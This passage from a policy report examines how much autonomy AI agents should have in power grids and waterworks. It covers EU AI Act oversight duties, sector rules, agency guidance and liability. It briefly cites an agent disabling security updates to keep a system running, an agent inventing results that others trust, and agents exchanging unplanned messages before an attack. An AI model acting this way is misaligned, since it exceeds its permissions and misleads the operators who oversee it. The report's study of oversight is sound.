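*Staggered responses* are easy to implement, but their effect depends on how the starting times are chosen. Suppose each of the 100,000 cars needs three hours of charging and the cheap period lasts six. If the apps choose random starting times within the first three hours, demand rises gradually but still reaches almost 700 MW, because the last cars start before the first ones finish. If half the cars start at the beginning and half start three hours later, demand stays at 350 MW. *New staggered time-of-use tariffs to mitigate the impact of electric vehicle charging* proposes prices that encourage such staggering and found, in an analysis of an Australian network, that they spread charging over the off-peak hours. Staggering is less suitable for emergencies, when every battery may need to respond immediately.

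*Shared limits* deal with the total directly. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network company give each charging company a share of the available capacity. A charging company would earn the most by using 40% to 70% of its share, and could lose part of its payment if it exceeded that share. The scheme is only an incentive and has not yet been trialled with live network data. For the two power lines, a control centre could enforce a firm limit by accepting one agent's order at a time and checking the next against the updated flows.

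Limits on agents have to apply to all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to agents that don't. According to the CFTC, financial exchanges already enforce common rules by automatically rejecting orders that are too large or too far from a reasonable price. RAND's simulation suggests that tight limits can greatly reduce performance, so operators should test how much freedom the agents can safely have.

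*Circuit breakers* stop automated activity when something looks wrong. The five-second pause worked in 2010, but the regulators, quoted by Benzinga, acknowledge that no market-wide circuit breaker tripped. An advisory committee also thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Disconnecting a power line protects it but pushes its load onto other lines, a problem similar to the one that trading firms' private pauses can cause.

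On a grid, a circuit breaker for agents should therefore suspend their permissions and hand over to conventional control while the grid keeps running. The handover needs to be staggered too, because if 100,000 waiting chargers lose contact with their scheduling service and all start charging at once as a precaution, they add the same 700 MW.

*Diverse suppliers* make the largest failures rarer but can make smaller ones more common. If five of the ten operators use one model and five use another, and the two models fail independently, all ten fail together in 0.01% of emergencies. But the chance that at least five fail rises from 1% to about 2%. Diversity is worthwhile if the grid can survive five wrong responses but not ten. The benefit shrinks if both models were trained on similar data or depend on the same cloud service. Operators also have to test and maintain more systems.

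*Joint testing* is the best way to find problems that appear only when agents interact. RAND recommends test environments where companies can try AI before using it on the grid, but testing one company's agent at a time would miss the problem with the two power lines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend running whole groups of agents and measuring the effect on the resource they share. Testers should also look for unplanned communication, such as the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

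Ten operators who each choose from three models can form 59,049 combinations, and updates add more, so nobody can test them all. Testers can start with the mix in use today, then test what happens when every operator uses the same model, when a wrong forecast reaches every agent, and when communications suddenly fail. Rival companies may not want to show one another their agents, but they could each give a copy to the grid operator, which could run them together on a simulated network.

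## Who decides how much autonomy is allowed?

The law currently leaves most decisions about an agent's autonomy to the company that uses it. EU law sets some binding limits, and older safety rules for power grids and nuclear plants restrict who may operate equipment. Most of what governments have written specifically about AI agents is voluntary.

### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones and leaves most others largely unregulated. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

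The EU AI Act classifies an AI system in infrastructure as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a *safety component* in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines critical infrastructure using a longer list from a 2022 EU directive, whose 11 critical sectors include health, food and wastewater. A European chemical plant like the one at Yokkaichi would be on neither list, though its AI could still be high-risk as part of a product that EU safety law covers. The Act largely leaves aircraft and railways to their own safety legislation.

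The meaning of "safety component" in the Act is not entirely clear. The definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. One example it gives is a system for monitoring water pressure.

| AI at the waterworks | Is it high-risk? |
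|---|---|
| Warns staff when water pressure is dangerous | Very likely, since it matches the preamble's example |
| Runs the pump | Unclear: its failure could cause a flood, but the waterworks can't function without pump control |
| Schedules maintenance | Unclear, and more likely if it can postpone work on safety equipment |
| Answers questions about bills | No |

If courts follow the preamble closely, a tool that only gives warnings could face stricter rules than a controller that runs the pump. A supplier can also avoid the high-risk category by judging for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

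### What must human oversight include?

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document them, test their robustness, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Under Article 14, suppliers must also design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

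Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit full automation. A water company may let an agent run a pump without approving each command, as long as someone can supervise it and intervene. But Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision or a share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a company could document its training and its stop button in detail without showing that anyone would press the button in time.

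These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council of the EU gave the delay its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, which include software |
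| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law |

Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Plant equipment can last 15 years, so a controller installed in 2027 could be exempt for much of its life. This gives companies a reason to install systems early and then avoid major changes, including some that would make them safer.

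### Manipulation and machinery

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

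The harm requirement excludes much of the influence described earlier. An agent that steers a customer to a tariff costing £40 more a year probably doesn't cause significant harm, although consumer law may still apply. An agent that deceives a resident into staying home during a flood could easily break the ban. If it exaggerated the danger to make the resident leave, that would also be manipulation, but the ban might not apply because he would probably come to no harm.

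The Machinery Regulation covers AI that performs safety functions in machines, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker comes close. If such a system has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before it goes into service is "self-evolving". A learned controller would usually not need the independent assessment if it only saves energy and conventional equipment provides the safety functions.

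### Does the Act suit AI agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay roughly the same afterwards, and that responsibility is clearly divided between the companies involved. These assumptions work badly for agents that plan, use tools and adapt. A maintenance agent might pass its assessment with access to pump histories, then gain access to the purchasing system a year later.

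Measuring an agent's performance is also harder than scoring single answers. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal and lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Many of its individual steps could have looked acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues also expect enforcement to be slow, because national authorities and the EU's AI Office share the job and governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise.

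The criticism applies much less to learned controllers. A controller with 12 settings and a fixed list of sensors has clear boundaries, and engineers can assess it again when they retrain it. The Act therefore suits the controllers that already run some plants better than it suits the language-model agents vendors are now announcing.

### Rules for grids, reactors and aircraft

Sector rules often limit autonomy indirectly, by specifying who may do a job. NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the main power grid in the United States and much of Canada, requires companies to staff real-time control positions with certified system operators, so a company can't replace them with an agent. But the position is still staffed if an agent prepares every order and a certified operator approves each one within seconds.

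NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to authorise and document changes to important control-room computers. These standards fit ordinary software, where a new version is an obvious change. It is less clear how they apply to a model that retrains every day, or to one that an outside supplier updates without changing anything on the company's computers.

US nuclear rules have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects its power or nuclear reaction. Using AI to plan maintenance or look for worn pumps is therefore much easier than letting it adjust the reactor's power. In a 2023 strategic plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described four levels of AI use. At the first two, the AI helps a person decide. At the third, it decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it needs no human intervention.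 The NRC expects higher levels to need more regulatory scrutiny, but the scale is a planning tool and does not authorise any level.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts AI systems into three main levels. AI assists a person at level 1, works with a person as a team at level 2 and acts largely on its own at level 3. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives developers detailed guidance only for the first two levels, so an air traffic tool that suggests how to divide the airspace has a clearer path to approval than one that makes the change itself. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

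### Guidance for operational technology

Two sets of non-binding international guidance fill some of the gaps in the law. CISA and its partners published the first, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

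The example for the second principle is an AI tool that predicts generator failures. Before buying it, a company decides that the tool must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%, with few false alarms. The company should also check whether an established technology could do the job. These steps discourage companies from adopting an agent first and looking for a use afterwards.

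CISA states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because it may be unreliable and can invent information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the advice does not rule out using a language model to summarise alarms or draft a work order. Many cases fall in between. For example, an agent that raises a tank's set point to save electricity is making an economic decision, but it is also making a safety decision if the new level leaves too little margin for a faulty sensor.

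The guidance also advises companies to limit how much AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop. Google's cooling system and the controller at Yokkaichi already act without approval for each command. Advice to "limit" such control still allows some of it, but CISA does not say how much.

Some of the most practical advice is about contracts. An operator should ask the vendor to disclose any AI in its products, report evidence that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator turn AI features off. It should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. These terms would help the companies in the SANS survey that did not know what their AI systems could do, though a small water company may lack the bargaining power to get them.

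### Guidance for AI agents

The second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), deals mainly with language-model agents in office IT. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance groups the risks into five categories.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
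|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system is badly set up | A customer service agent relies on an old permission that it should have checked again |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
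| Structural | Errors spread between agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs hide which one made the mistake |

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Yet they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. Companies that follow the advice strictly would have to withdraw some of those agents. The agencies do not explain how to withdraw them, or who decides whether a task is low-risk.

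The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need a person's approval. High-impact actions and requests to delete logs should always need it. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they all use the same model.

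Until standards and tests improve, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Suppose an agent finds pump settings that should save £100 a month at each of 40 pumping stations. Trying them at one station for the first month would save £100 instead of £4,000, but if the settings damaged the pumps, the company would have one station to repair instead of 40. The company should also keep the old settings so that it can restore them.

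Singapore released a voluntary framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, and China's internet regulator published its own policy on agents on 8 May. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Singapore's framework as the only formal one specifically for agents, which seems too strong given China's policy. Singapore's framework suggests human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. An agent could close repair orders on pumps every day without doing anything irreversible or unusual, so the company would have to recognise in advance that those decisions are high-stakes.

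### Matching autonomy to the task

Researchers have proposed more detailed ways to divide decisions between people and AI. Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth mode, "human in command", to the three introduced earlier and suggest when to use each.

| Mode | Role of people | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | No routine part | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Monitor and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and stable operation |
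| Human in the loop | Approve each action beforehand | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large failures and disasters |

A single system may need several modes. An electricity company could let software balance the grid, have an engineer monitor the software's maintenance forecasts, and require human approval before reconnecting a district after a power cut. Sharma and Pursiainen also match the modes to sectors, mainly for robots and autonomous vehicles. For drones that inspect power lines and pipelines, they recommend a person on or in the loop, with people in command during a large outage. For hospitals, they make human approval the default.

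Sharma and Pursiainen's criteria conflict when a decision is both urgent and dangerous. Preventing a chain of grid failures may require action within milliseconds, which favors full automation, but a mistake could black out a region, which favors human approval. They choose automation here, provided the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. This is sensible, but it makes the safeguards more important than the choice of mode. Their paper argues for the scheme but does not test whether it reduces accidents.

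Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose a framework for energy systems in which an agent can use the grid's existing decision software. The agent works within a structure of authorisation and accountability that companies must build before it starts. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) focus on automated cyber defence in the energy sector, where attacks can develop faster than people can respond. They want explicit thresholds for calling in a person, records that auditors can check, and coordination across borders.

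The most detailed of these proposals is AAIGF-E, an April 2026 framework for electricity companies. Its author's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, lists 111 controls in 11 areas and a follow-up paper that uses them to look for gaps in NERC's cybersecurity standards. A checklist like this can help a company find something it has forgotten, but the number of controls doesn't measure safety. A small company could spend more time documenting all 111 than testing the few that would stop a dangerous command.

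### Should agents earn more autonomy?

Another approach is staged release, described earlier, in which an agent gains authority as it builds a track record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this "graduated autonomy", including reducing an agent's authority after failures. Staged release uses evidence from the company's own plant, which is better than trusting the vendor's tests.

The evidence takes time to collect. Suppose a water company will let its agent send pump orders without approval once it is 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. By the earlier calculation, it needs about 3,000 harmless orders in a row. At 20 orders a day, that takes 150 days, and the company should restart the count for each new version of the model.

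The company also has to count every harmful order the agent gives, including those that cause no damage. If a supervisor blocks three harmful orders during those 150 days, the plant's record is perfect even though the agent has failed three times. If the supervisor misses harmful orders that happen to cause no damage, the record makes both the agent and the supervisor look more reliable than they are. Someone should therefore check a sample of the orders independently.

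Even a good record on 3,000 small changes in pump speed is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a burst main. For rare emergencies, a company may never collect enough experience to justify removing human approval, so it needs simulations and separate safeguards, or has to leave the decision with people.

### Who answers for a shared mistake?

Suppose a waterworks agent orders too high a flow, and the tank overflows and floods a nearby house. Any one of four parties could have prevented the flood. The model's developer had released an update that made the model misread some sensor labels. The vendor had built a tool that accepted unsafe flows. The water company had installed the update without testing it, and a supervisor had approved the order after looking at it for 29 seconds.

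Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. The AI Act divides duties between the developer of the model, the provider of the finished system and the company that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents leave these companies knowing even less about one another's work. The developer may not know that its model runs a pump, while the water company can't see what changed in a model update. Requiring suppliers to disclose more helps, but it does not settle who should have acted.

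The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and doesn't set up a system for compensating victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software. The owner of the flooded house could claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. If several companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any of them. These rules protect only individuals, so the water company would have to rely on its contracts to recover its own losses.

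How the companies share the loss affects who has a reason to prevent the next one. Suppose such mistakes cost £100,000 a year on average, and the vendor could halve that by spending £20,000 a year on better limits. If four parties each bear a quarter of the loss, the change would save them £50,000 in total, but the vendor would save only £12,500, less than it spent. The vendor would need to bear at least 40% of the loss to recover its spending, or the water company could pay for the change.

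Good records make any division of responsibility easier to apply. CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. At the waterworks, the logs should also record which model version was running, what the supervisor saw, and which limits were in force.

### Does a named supervisor only take the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

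In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

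The driver was partly to blame, and a named supervisor is useful. Someone needs clear authority to stop an agent, and people may check more carefully if they know they will have to explain their decisions. Without a supervisor, nobody would be on the spot to deal with a danger the engineers had not foreseen.

But a supervisor should be held responsible only for mistakes they could reasonably have avoided. At the waterworks, that might include ignoring a clear alarm, but it should not include missing a mislabelled sensor in 29 seconds, because the company decided how many orders each person had to review. A fair job description would give the supervisor the right to slow the agent down or switch it off without penalty, and would name a senior manager who is responsible for staffing, training and testing.

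Article 14 of the AI Act partly supports this division, since suppliers must make oversight possible and companies that use high-risk systems must choose competent people with real authority to oversee them. Until those duties apply in December 2027, a company can name a supervisor as responsible for an agent's decisions without having to show under the Act that the supervisor could have changed them.
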